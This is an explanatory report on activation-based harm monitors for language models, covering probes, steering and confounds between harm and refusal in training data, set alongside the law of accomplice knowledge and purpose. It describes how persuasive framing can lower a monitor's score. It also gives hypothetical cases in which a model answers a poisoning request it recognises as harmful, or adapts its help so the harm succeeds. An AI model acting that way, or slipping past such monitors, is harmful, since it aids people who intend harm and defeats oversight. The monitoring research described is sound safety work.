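# Telling a language model's recognition of harm apart from its willingness to assist

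## Noticing harm and agreeing to help: the two states and how they are read

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to answer most requests and refuse some. This training is imperfect, so developers also run monitors, separate programs that flag requests and replies that look harmful. Some monitors read the text, while others read the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Those numbers may reflect both whether the model registers a request as harmful and whether it is willing to help, which are easy to confuse. A model can register harm in a request and still answer it, or refuse a request without registering any harm. Criminal law similarly distinguishes knowing that one's help serves a crime from wanting the crime to succeed.

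*Recognition of harm* means an internal state of the model that varies with whether a request or text is harmful, regardless of what the model then does. A smoke detector recognises smoke in the same sense, so the term doesn't imply understanding or experience. A *disposition to comply* is an internal state that predicts whether the model will help or refuse, and changing that state changes the outcome. This report uses "willingness" only as shorthand for that disposition.

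### One request, four cases

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an uncle with a weak heart is leaving them a house in his will, and asks which poisonous garden plant would go unnoticed in a cup of tea. Whether or not the model recognizes the harm, it may answer or decline.

| Harm registered? | Reply | Seen from outside | Inside the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Declines | A refusal | The harm signal is present and the model refuses |
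| Yes | Names a plant | An answer | The harm signal is present and the model answers regardless |
| No | Names a plant | An answer | The request passes for an ordinary gardening question |
| No | Declines | A refusal | Something else sets off the refusal, such as a habit of declining medical questions |

An observer sees only whether a model answers or refuses, so the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model turns down, combines the first row with the fourth, and the share it answers combines the second with the third. Two models could each receive 100 requests like this one and refuse 80. The first recognizes the harm in all 100 and answers 20 anyway. The second recognizes it in 60 and refuses those, refuses 20 more because of some word in them, and answers the last 20 as gardening questions. Although their refusal rates are identical, a monitor that detected recognition of harm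 would catch all 20 requests that the first model answers and none of the 20 that the second answers.

The same distinction applies to harmless requests. A parent might ask which garden plants could poison a toddler. This is close to the harmless half of a *matched pair*, which is a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording. If the model refuses, which researchers call over-refusal, it may have registered harm that was not there, or it may have refused without registering any.

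Even when researchers look only at a model's replies, whether it refused depends on how they define refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, generate one reply per request and count it as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, so a refusal worded differently counts as an answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, draws eight replies per request and has judge models sort each into complied, refused or deflected. The request counts as answered if at least one reply complied, even if the other seven refused.

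### What there is to read inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is turned into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector between layers the *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors, one per token per layer, are the *activations* that a monitor can read. We write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and token t.

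Information also moves between tokens, but only forwards, so the activation at one token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the request about the uncle, the activation at "garden" cannot reflect the cup of tea, which is mentioned later. The activation at the last token of the user's instruction is the first that can reflect the whole request.

A chat model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, and a *chat template* adds control tokens to show who is speaking. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, shows the usual arrangement: a marker that opens the user's turn, the message itself, a marker that closes the turn and, in many models, another that opens the assistant's turn. So a few template tokens usually come between the user's last word and the first word of the reply. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations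 differ because each one can incorporate information from the instruction before it.

The model computes the first token of its reply from the final-layer activation at the last template token, which ends the input. As Mishra and colleagues point out, whatever tips the reply towards "Sorry" or "Sure" must therefore be present there. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at this position with activations at the last token of the instruction to test whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal of it. The activation at the end of the instruction can reflect the content of the request, while the activation at the end of the input can reflect both that content and the reply about to begin. Position alone therefore does not show which of the two a monitor detects.

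### Directions and projections

A monitor has to reduce thousands of numbers to one. The standard method, which Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, set out, is to find a direction by a difference of means. Collect a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record h(ℓ, t) for each prompt at one fixed layer and token position, and average within each set. If m₊ is the harmful average and m₋ the harmless average, the direction is

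v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

where the double bars stand for length. Dividing by the length leaves a vector of length 1 that points from the harmless average towards the harmful one. The projection of a new activation h onto v is the dot product

p = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

and it measures how far h lies along that line.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts have activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two harmless ones have (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects to 6.4 on v and the harmless average to 1.4. A new request at (3, 2) projects to 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, slightly below the midpoint of 3.9, so it falls on the harmless side.

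Adding 2v to that new activation moves it to (4.2, 3.6) and raises its projection to 5.4, well onto the harmful side. Researchers call this *steering* and use it to test whether the model's behaviour changes with the projection. Some, including Chua and colleagues, also divide the projection by the length of h, which gives the cosine of the angle between h and v. This keeps a long vector from scoring high just because it is long.

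### Probes, thresholds and errors

A direction with a cut-off already works as a simple *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. More often an optimiser fits the probe's weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure: each training text carries a label, 1 or 0, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to bring the scores as close to the labels as it can. For a linear probe on a single activation the score is

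s = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a fitted vector, b is a fitted constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When a text has many tokens, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages w · h over all of them before adding b. A threshold τ then turns the score into a decision, and the system flags any text that scores above τ.

The choice of τ determines which errors the monitor makes. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With τ at 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three harmful requests, a *true-positive rate* of 67%. It also flags one of the four harmless requests, a *false-block rate* of 25% (many papers write "false-positive rate" or "false-alarm rate"). If the developer lowers τ to 0.25, the monitor flags all three harmful requests and two of the harmless ones.

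*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a machine learning teaching page, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The seven requests above form 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

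A monitor with a good AUROC may still block too many harmless requests to be usable. At a false-block rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 10,000 of them. Any monitor can catch more harm by flagging more requests, so a fair comparison fixes the false-block rate first. Karne sets each threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues set it so that the monitor flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, which lets them compare the monitor with the model's own refusals as a way of detecting harm. Karne also computes the true-positive rate separately for requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, because, Karne argues, a flag adds nothing where the model would have refused anyway.

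### Why the training data confuse harm with refusal

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so in most collections of prompts, the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. If that holds for every training example, a probe can match all its labels by tracking either harm or the coming refusal, and its accuracy on similar data doesn't show which it learned.

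A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the first entry of an activation be 1 when the model registers harm and 0 when it does not, and the second be 1 when a refusal is coming and 0 when an answer is. Harmful requests that the model refuses are at (1, 1), and harmless requests that it answers are at (0, 0). The normalized difference of means is v = (0.71, 0.71), which weights harm and refusal equally. The training data lacked the other two kinds of request. The poisoner's request, which the model answers, is at (1, 0), and the parent's harmless request, which it refuses, is at (0, 1). Both project to 0.71 on v, so no threshold can separate them. If the training data had contained all four kinds in equal numbers, labels for harm would have produced v = (1, 0) and labels for refusal v = (0, 1).

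Actual training sets often resemble the lopsided version. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a monitor that uses activations at the end of the instruction. Mishra and colleagues reconstruct its training set as 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless requests that the model answered. The original recipe also includes some harmful requests that the model answered, but safety-trained models answer so few of the standard harmful prompts that almost all the harmful examples are still ones the model refused.

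Directions have the same weakness. Chua and colleagues compute a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction" from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts with the same formula. The only difference is the token position, which is the last token of the instruction for harmfulness and a template token after it for refusal. Because both directions use the same labels, the labels alone cannot justify the two names. Justifying them requires further tests of what each direction tracks and does.

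Mishra and colleagues write the general case as a mixture. For a prompt x, the monitor's score is

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. P represents the model's plan and increases with the probability that the model will refuse, and ε is a remainder. Nobody can recover a and b from the scores, because the model forms its plan from many of the same features used in the judgment. Testing the monitor against harm labels does not help either, because a score based only on J and a score based only on P both do well where harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses.

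The mixture matters to developers. When P dominates, a persuasive framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the monitor's score, so the monitor fails on the requests where it is most needed. A score in which J dominates could in principle still flag those requests, and could clear harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses.

One remedy is to find the missing kinds of example, which are harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues sort instructions into four groups by whether they are harmful and whether the model refuses them. They compute a cluster centre for each of the two ordinary groups, refused harmful and accepted harmless, then check which centre the instructions in the other two groups are closer to.

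Another remedy is to change the labels. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), a paper on models that search for material and write reports, describes two separate probes. The refusal probe was trained on 5,234 replies that a judge model had labeled as refusals or non-refusals. The prompts included harmless chat, requests that tend to provoke over-refusal, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The harmfulness probe was trained on labels based on the harmfulness of the input. Its data also included harmful responses from a model modified not to refuse, which added harmful text without refusals, something ordinary prompt collections contain little of.

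*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) divides each conversation into chunks and labels each chunk separately. A single label for the whole conversation would label a harmful request and the harmless refusal that follows it the same way. Finer labels still show only what a score varies with, so other experiments change the activations and observe what the model does.

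## What the law requires of a person who helps another's crime

Criminal courts regularly have to decide whether someone who helped with a crime only knew about it or also wanted it to succeed. The question arises because a person can be guilty of a crime without carrying out any part of it. US federal law can punish anyone who aids and abets an offence as a *principal*, the term for the person who commits it. The helper is called an *accessory* or *accomplice*, and an accomplice to murder is convicted of murder.

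Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, notes that handing over a weapon, acting as lookout or offering encouragement is enough help for accomplice liability, and that prosecutors need not show that the crime would have failed otherwise. Since almost any contribution counts, guilt depends mostly on the helper's state of mind, or *mens rea*. American courts have disagreed for more than a century about what that state of mind must be.

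### Four mental states

The American Law Institute drafted the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have drawn on. Section 2.02 defines four mental states. Suppose a farmer burns down an old barn, and a man sleeping inside dies.

- The farmer acts *purposely* if killing the man is the farmer's conscious object, the reason for lighting the fire.
- The farmer acts *knowingly* if the fire is for the insurance money, but the farmer has seen the man inside and is practically certain that he will die.
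- The farmer acts *recklessly* if the farmer knows that people sometimes sleep in the barn and lights the fire without looking. Under the Code this means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- The farmer acts *negligently* if the thought of a sleeper never occurs to the farmer, although the boots and blanket by the door would have alerted any reasonable person.

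The farmer who wants the insurance money may be as sure that the man will die as the farmer who wants him dead. If the man woke up and walked out, the first farmer would be relieved, while the second would go after him. Both have committed murder under the Code, so the distinction between purpose and knowledge rarely matters for the person who lights the fire. But it can determine whether a helper is convicted of murder or not convicted at all.

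### What an accomplice must want

Under section 2.06 of the Code, a person is an accomplice to an offence if they aid it, or agree or try to aid it, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. A neighbour who sells the farmer petrol, knowing what it is for, is not an accomplice on those facts alone.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #22* (2018), a proposed criminal code for Washington, D.C., contains a similar rule and explains it in more detail. The helper must consciously desire to assist and consciously desire that the criminal conduct take place. In the commission's example, a car salesman persuades a customer to buy a car, aware that the customer will use it to rob a bank. The salesman meant to make the sale, but he is an accomplice only if he also wanted to promote the robbery.

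The purpose requirement applies to the principal's conduct. For the results of that conduct, such as a death, the Code requires the helper to have only the mental state that the offence itself requires. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission gives the example of someone who hands a drunk companion a knife and urges the companion to throw it at a third person. Each is judged on their own state of mind, so if the helper planned the death and the thrower only wanted a thrill, the helper can be guilty of murder and the thrower of manslaughter. The convictions would be reversed if the thrower planned the death and the helper only wanted a thrill.

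To convict someone of aiding another's crime, Minnesota's courts require separate findings of knowledge and intent. In State v. Huber (2016), a case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*, Timothy Huber drove his father to a farm, where the father shot a man with whom Huber had been feuding. Huber said he was in the barn at the time and had not known what his father would do. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly explained what "intentionally aiding" means. The jurors had to find both that Huber knew his father was going to commit a crime and that he intended his own presence or actions to further it, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

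### The supplier who knows and does not care

The hardest cases involve suppliers who know what their customer is planning and are indifferent to it. In United States v. Peoni (1938), Peoni had sold counterfeit money to a man who resold it, and prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the second buyer to possess it. Judge Learned Hand overturned the conviction. He wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and Peoni had no interest in what happened to the notes after the first sale.

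Two years later, another federal appeals court took the opposite view in Backun v. United States. It reasoned that a seller who knows the buyer will use the goods to commit a felony can be an accomplice, because the seller could have refused to sell. Girgis quotes the lawyer Baruch Weiss's tally of how federal courts answered the question between 1870 and 1998, with answers including yes, no, usually, sometimes, and yes if the help was substantial.

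Backun's argument has some force. A supplier usually loses little by refusing a sale, and one who won't do so to prevent a serious crime seems blameworthy. Girgis accepts that such a supplier might deserve punishment for a separate offence, but gives two reasons not to convict the supplier of the customer's crime. First, a supplier who merely knows about the crime is not disposed to promote it and would do nothing to save the plan if it began to fail. Second, ordinary dealings often make other people's offences more likely, so if knowledge were enough for conviction, many people could be prosecuted for what others do.

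A California court took a middle position in People v. Lauria (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which is a different offence from aiding and abetting but raised the same question about intent. The court held that a jury may infer intent from knowledge when the supplier has a stake in the crime, for instance by charging criminals inflated prices, when the goods or services have no legitimate use, or when the volume of criminal business is out of all proportion to legitimate demand. None of this was true of Lauria, and prostitution was only a misdemeanour. For serious felonies, such as extorting a ransom or distributing heroin, the court thought that knowledge alone might be enough.

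English courts have been harder on the indifferent supplier. In National Coal Board v. Gamble (1959), a weighbridge operator employed by the Board told a lorry driver that his load of coal was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The Board was guilty of aiding the driver's offence, even though it gained nothing from the extra weight. Mr Justice Devlin compared the Board to a man who sells a gun for a murder, who can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit. In English law, the helper must intend to help but need not want the crime to happen.

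In R v. Jogee (2016), the UK Supreme Court left that rule in place but corrected another. For about three decades, courts had convicted people who joined in one crime and merely foresaw that a companion might commit another, often murder. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, and that foresight is evidence from which a jury may, but need not, infer an intention to assist. It added that an arms supplier could intend to assist without positively intending that a particular offence take place. The neighbour who sells the petrol could therefore be an accomplice in England but not under the Model Penal Code.

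### Making knowing help a separate offence

Some legislatures have created an offence between full liability and none. New York follows the Code in requiring intent for accomplices, but it also has an offence of *criminal facilitation*. This covers a person who believes it probable that they are aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, provides that person with the means or opportunity, and in fact aids a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour. Facilitating murder is a felony, but it carries a much shorter sentence than murder.

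England's Serious Crime Act 2007 has three offences of this kind. Section 44 applies to someone who intends to encourage or assist an offence, and foreseeing the assistance is not the same as intending it. Section 45 requires only that the person believe that the offence will take place and that their act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers a helper who believes that at least one of several offences will follow but does not know which, such as someone who lends a van believing that the borrower will use it for either a robbery or a kidnapping. All three apply even if nobody commits the crime. Unlike New York's offence, they generally carry the same maximum sentence as the crime the helper anticipated. Defendants have a defence if they prove that it was reasonable to act as they did.

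### An alternative to both tests

Girgis compares three helpers to argue that neither knowledge nor purpose is the right test for complicity. A cashier sells a hammer, knowing that the customer will use it to break into a house. A driver agrees to wait outside during a burglary but is paid in advance, and so doesn't care whether the burglary succeeds. A third person hands over a knife so that someone else can commit a murder. Girgis thinks the driver and the person who hands over the knife are accomplices, but the cashier is not.

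| Helper | Knowledge test | Purpose test | Girgis's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashier who sells the hammer | Accomplice | Not an accomplice | Not an accomplice |
| Driver paid in advance | Accomplice | Not an accomplice | Accomplice |
| Person who hands over the knife | Accomplice | Accomplice | Accomplice |

The philosopher Gideon Yaffe had already tried to find a test between the two. An intention normally disposes people to take steps towards what they intend, and not to reopen the decision over facts they have already considered. Yaffe proposed that an accomplice's intention to aid the crime need only have the second effect. The driver would meet this test, because the driver settled on driving despite its connection with the burglary. Girgis doubts that such an intention exists. If the burglary is part of what the driver intends, it is hard to see how the driver could have no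 disposition to bring it about.

Girgis solves this by looking at the helper's attitude to the principal's plan instead of to the crime. On this account, a helper is an accomplice if they intend the principal to form or keep a plan to commit the offence, and neither expect nor intend the plan to fail. If the burglar wavered beforehand, the driver would encourage him, since nobody needs a getaway driver without a burglary. If guards turned up during the burglary, the driver would do nothing to save it. The cashier would do nothing in either case. Because of the condition about failure, someone who encourages a killer's plan so that the police can catch the killer in the act is not an accomplice.

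Girgis raises an objection to this test. The driver could say that any driving job would have done, even a lift to the baths, just as the cashier needs the customer to have only some use for a hammer. Girgis replies that hammers have many legitimate uses, while secret getaways arranged in advance have few. This is close to one of the circumstances in Lauria, so the new test may lead courts back to much the same evidence. The test also depends on what the helper would have done if the principal had wavered. In most cases the principal never wavered, so a jury would have to guess from what did happen.

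### When knowledge amounts to intent

The US Supreme Court quotes Hand's formula from Peoni with approval, but it has also treated knowledge as sufficient for people who take an active part in a crime. Justus Rosemond went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and someone from the sellers' car fired at him, though witnesses disagreed about who it was. Federal law adds a mandatory sentence for using a gun in a drug crime, and prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had aided whoever did.

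In *Justus C. Rosemond, Petitioner v. United States*, Justice Kagan (2014), writing for the Court, held that someone who actively takes part in a drug deal, knowing beforehand that a confederate will have a gun, intends an armed drug deal, even if that person didn't want the gun there. Rosemond's lawyers gave the example of a driver who spends the whole journey trying to persuade an accomplice to leave the gun behind. In the Court's view, a driver who then goes ahead anyway has chosen to take part in an armed crime.

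The knowledge must come early enough for the person to walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the jurors could have convicted Rosemond even if he learned of the gun only when it went off. The justices therefore set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, disagreed on this point. According to SCOTUSblog, Alito would have convicted someone who carried on after finding out late, unless that person could prove a defence.

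Rosemond probably does not support applying the knowledge test to suppliers, though it may appear to. Everyone in the sellers' car already wanted the drug deal to succeed, so knowing about the gun extended that aim to a more dangerous version of the same crime. Someone who sells petrol or hammers over a counter has no such aim.

### Companies that serve everyone

The Court has since considered three civil cases against companies that knew some of their customers were breaking the law. The companies faced damages rather than criminal punishment, but in two of the cases the justices drew on the criminal law of accomplices.

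In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social-media companies under a federal law that allows civil claims against those who aid and abet terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the claim, holding that aiding and abetting means conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user and, at most, knew what it was doing and failed to stop it.

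The U.S. Supreme Court relied more directly on criminal law to decide a civil suit in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico sued seven American gun makers over weapons that traffickers had carried to its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for makers that knowingly break gun laws themselves. Mexico argued that the makers had done so by aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers.

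The justices unanimously disagreed. They had little doubt that such sales took place and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers wanted the sales to happen or acted to make them succeed. Its complaint did not identify particular illegal sales or the dealers responsible, and the makers sold to distributors, not to the dealers themselves. Failing to supervise the dealers was an omission, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice. An ordinary merchant also does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

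For contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to Direct Sales (1943), in which it had upheld the criminal conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. A typical doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy was sending one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The pharmacy must have known from the quantity that he was supplying morphine illegally, and its discounts and sales tactics showed that it wanted the trade to grow.

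Cox Communications, an internet provider, knew much more than the gun makers did about which of its customers were breaking the law. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices over two years identifying accounts that were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

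On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. According to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, the Court held that Cox had neither induced its users' infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. Seven justices treated these as the only two ways to show the intent that contributory copyright liability requires. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for liability. They accepted that intent can sometimes follow from knowledge, when someone acts while substantially certain of the consequences, but found that the evidence against Cox did not show such intent.

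Ochoa thinks the majority overlooked the difference between selling a product and running a service. A company that sells a video recorder never finds out what each buyer does with it. An internet provider has a continuing relationship with its subscribers, can learn that a specific one is infringing, and must then decide whether to keep serving that person. This seems right, and it is relevant to any online service. But Cox is a copyright decision, and the majority took its two routes from earlier copyright cases and the patent statute, so it does not set the test for criminal accomplices.

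### Inferring intent from conduct

Defendants seldom admit that they wanted a crime to succeed, so prosecutors have to prove that intent from the defendants' actions. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two prosecutions that ended very differently.

Backpage.com was a classified-advertising site that the US Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 the department seized it and charged seven people. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderation, and limited how many reports of child exploitation they sent to a national centre. After a competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win that business. Two officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors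 won convictions against three others at trial. The charges under the federal Travel Act were for the officers' own offences, not for aiding someone else's, but they required a similar intent to promote or facilitate the unlawful activity.

Prosecutors brought charges against FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for online pharmacies, which sold them to customers who had filled out a questionnaire but had no valid prescription. They alleged that federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned the company, and that it kept shipping even after pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. The Department of Justice dropped the case four days into the trial, just after the judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop.

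Just Security draws three cues from the comparison.

- **How specific the help was.** Backpage's staff rewrote individual ads so that they would escape detection. FedEx carried parcels.
- **Whom it served.** Advice on disguising a prostitution ad is useful only to someone placing one. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else.
- **Whether the business was shaped around the crime.** Backpage adapted its site and its strategy to profit from prostitution ads, while FedEx had not adapted its deliveries to illegal pharmacies.

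Two cases are not much to generalise from, and the FedEx case never reached a verdict. The government dropped it without explaining why, and a rival, UPS, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. But the cues fit the older decisions well. Direct Sales gave special discounts to a particular lawbreaker. In MGM v. Grokster, a 2005 civil case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court inferred an unlawful objective partly because the companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service shut down by copyright holders. The companies had also built no filters, and their advertising income rose with use of the software. As Ochoa notes, the justices cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough alone.

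Companies that make AI systems would be hard to convict as accomplices on this approach. Just Security points out that a tool with many legitimate uses gives little evidence that its developer wanted anyone to use it unlawfully. The cue about specific help is also hard to apply, because a chatbot may give a user detailed advice on a particular crime without any employee seeing the conversation. Backpage's edits were good evidence because employees made them and knew their purpose, whereas a chatbot's detailed reply is not that kind of evidence about anyone at the company. Prosecutors would instead have to look at what staff knew about such requests and how they designed and marketed the product in light of that knowledge.

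Prosecutors may instead charge a company with a crime of its own, for which recklessness can be enough. Indiana prosecutors tried this against Ford after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company that operated it. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a video stream. The mental states at issue were the executives' in the first case and the driver's in the second, not the machine's.

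### Wilful blindness and innocent agents

If guilt depends on knowledge, people have a reason to avoid finding things out. The doctrine of *wilful blindness* is meant to stop them from benefiting when they do. The Supreme Court set out a test in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a civil patent case. As Ochoa summarises it, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must also take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The test excludes someone who merely knows of a substantial risk, which is recklessness, and someone who should have known of it, which is negligence.

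The Model Penal Code's version is easier to satisfy because it does not require deliberate avoidance. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

Wilful blindness can count as knowledge, but not as purpose. Suppose the neighbour strongly suspects what the petrol is for and cuts the farmer off before the farmer can explain. The neighbour may count as knowing about the fire but would still not be an accomplice under the Code, which requires purpose. Where knowledge is enough for liability, as it can be in England, the neighbour could be liable.

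In the opposite case, the helper really doesn't know. Suppose the farmer wants the sleeping man dead, tells a hired hand that the barn is empty, and asks the hand to burn it. The hand who lights the fire is an *innocent agent*, a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. Under section 2.06 of the Code, the farmer is guilty of murder as if the farmer had lit the fire. If the hand hears coughing from inside, understands what it means and lights the fire anyway, the hand is no longer an innocent agent.

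Criminal law has traditionally treated tools in much the same way, holding the person who operates them responsible. On this view, a user who deceives a chatbot into helping with a crime is the principal, and a court need not decide what the chatbot knew or wanted, or whether it can know or want anything. Just Security argues, however, that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor.

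### Is purpose really worse than knowledge?

All these rules assume that wanting a harm is worse than accepting it. Antill, in *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, challenges this ranking. The usual defence relies on what people would do if circumstances changed, as with the two farmers. The farmer who would go after the escaping man seems to bear him more ill will and is harder to stop, while a fence around the man would protect him from the other farmer.

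Antill replies that it also matters how the offender would act if another way to get what they want appeared. Some people who kill on purpose would have taken any alternative they could find, even one that required sacrifice. Antill calls this disposition an *avoidance commitment*. The main example comes from research by the criminologists Angela Browne and Kirk Williams on killings by women. More than half of the victims were intimate partners, and in those cases between 75% and 93% of the women reported that the partner had abused them. Many had found no legal or other means of escape.

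Antill contrasts them with Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. Chauvin's convictions did not require proof that he intended the death. But he had ways to make the arrest without endangering Floyd, and he did not use them. Antill argues that a callous person who acts recklessly or even negligently can therefore show less concern for a victim than a reluctant person who kills on purpose. Legislatures could add a test for avoidance commitments to the four mental states, or replace them with it.

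Antill concedes that obstacles work better against callous offenders than against purposeful ones, but disputes how much this should matter. Antill argues, based on research on policing and institutions, that it is often easier to give desperate people alternatives than to protect everyone from indifferent people.

Antill mainly compares purpose with the two lowest mental states, but the argument also applies to knowledge. The farmer who burns the barn for the insurance money knows the man is asleep inside and doesn't bother to wake him. Under the purpose test, a supplier who knows that a customer is planning a murder, and wouldn't give up a small profit to prevent it, is not an accomplice, while someone who purposely helps with the same murder is a full accomplice, even after trying every other way out of a desperate situation. Reluctance makes no difference under Rosemond either, since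 a driver who begged for the gun to be left behind is as guilty as one who was glad to see it.

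## Which legal state each internal signal resembles

Criminal law distinguishes between what helpers know, what they decide to do and what they want to happen. Inside a language model, recognition of harm roughly resembles knowledge, and a disposition to comply roughly resembles the decision to help. Purpose would need a third signal, an aim, because a model can recognize harm and be ready to help without the harmful outcome influencing what it does.

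### Recognition of harm and knowledge

If a model registers harm in the request about the uncle's tea, it has the kind of information that would make a shopkeeper a knowing supplier. However, recognition is closer to knowing a fact than to knowing that a result will follow. The request reveals what the plant is for, but whether anyone dies depends on what the user does next.

Legal knowledge also requires something close to certainty, while a probe gives a graded score. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean the model is 60% sure of anything, because an optimiser fitted the probe to labels that people chose. A middling score could reflect the awareness of risk that the law calls recklessness, or just a harmless request that shares some vocabulary with harmful ones.

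It also matters whether the model uses the information. A shop's security camera might record a customer describing a murder plan while the clerk hears nothing. Similarly, a probe may detect information about harm that plays no part in producing the reply. Researchers can check by changing the signal and seeing whether the reply changes. Until they do, the signal could be more like the camera's recording than the clerk's knowledge.

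### A disposition to comply and the decision to help

A clerk who sells weedkiller to anyone with money will sell it to a poisoner. Someone who knows the shop could predict the sale, and the manager could prevent it with a new rule. A disposition to comply is like this clerk's readiness to sell. We can't infer from that readiness whether the clerk wants anyone to die, and the clerk might be horrified to hear of a death.

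A model that registers harm and is also disposed to comply resembles the National Coal Board in the case of the overloaded lorry. The Board's state of mind was enough for guilt in England but would not be enough under the Model Penal Code. A model that complies without registering harm is more like the innocent agent who burns down a barn believing it to be empty.

Accomplice law has no category for over-refusal. A shopkeeper who turns away a harmless customer has not helped with any crime, so courts have had no reason to ask what the shopkeeper knew. The legal comparison therefore works much better for requests that a model answers than for harmless requests that it refuses.

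### What would count as evidence of an aim

An aim is a state in which the harmful outcome itself guides what the model does. One way to test for purpose in a person is to consider what they would do if the plan began to fail, and researchers could test a model similarly. Suppose the model has named a plant, and the user then mentions that the uncle has given up tea. If the model starts working out, unprompted, how else the poison could reach him, it is adapting its help so that the harm succeeds, whereas a model that merely complies would just answer whatever the user asks next.

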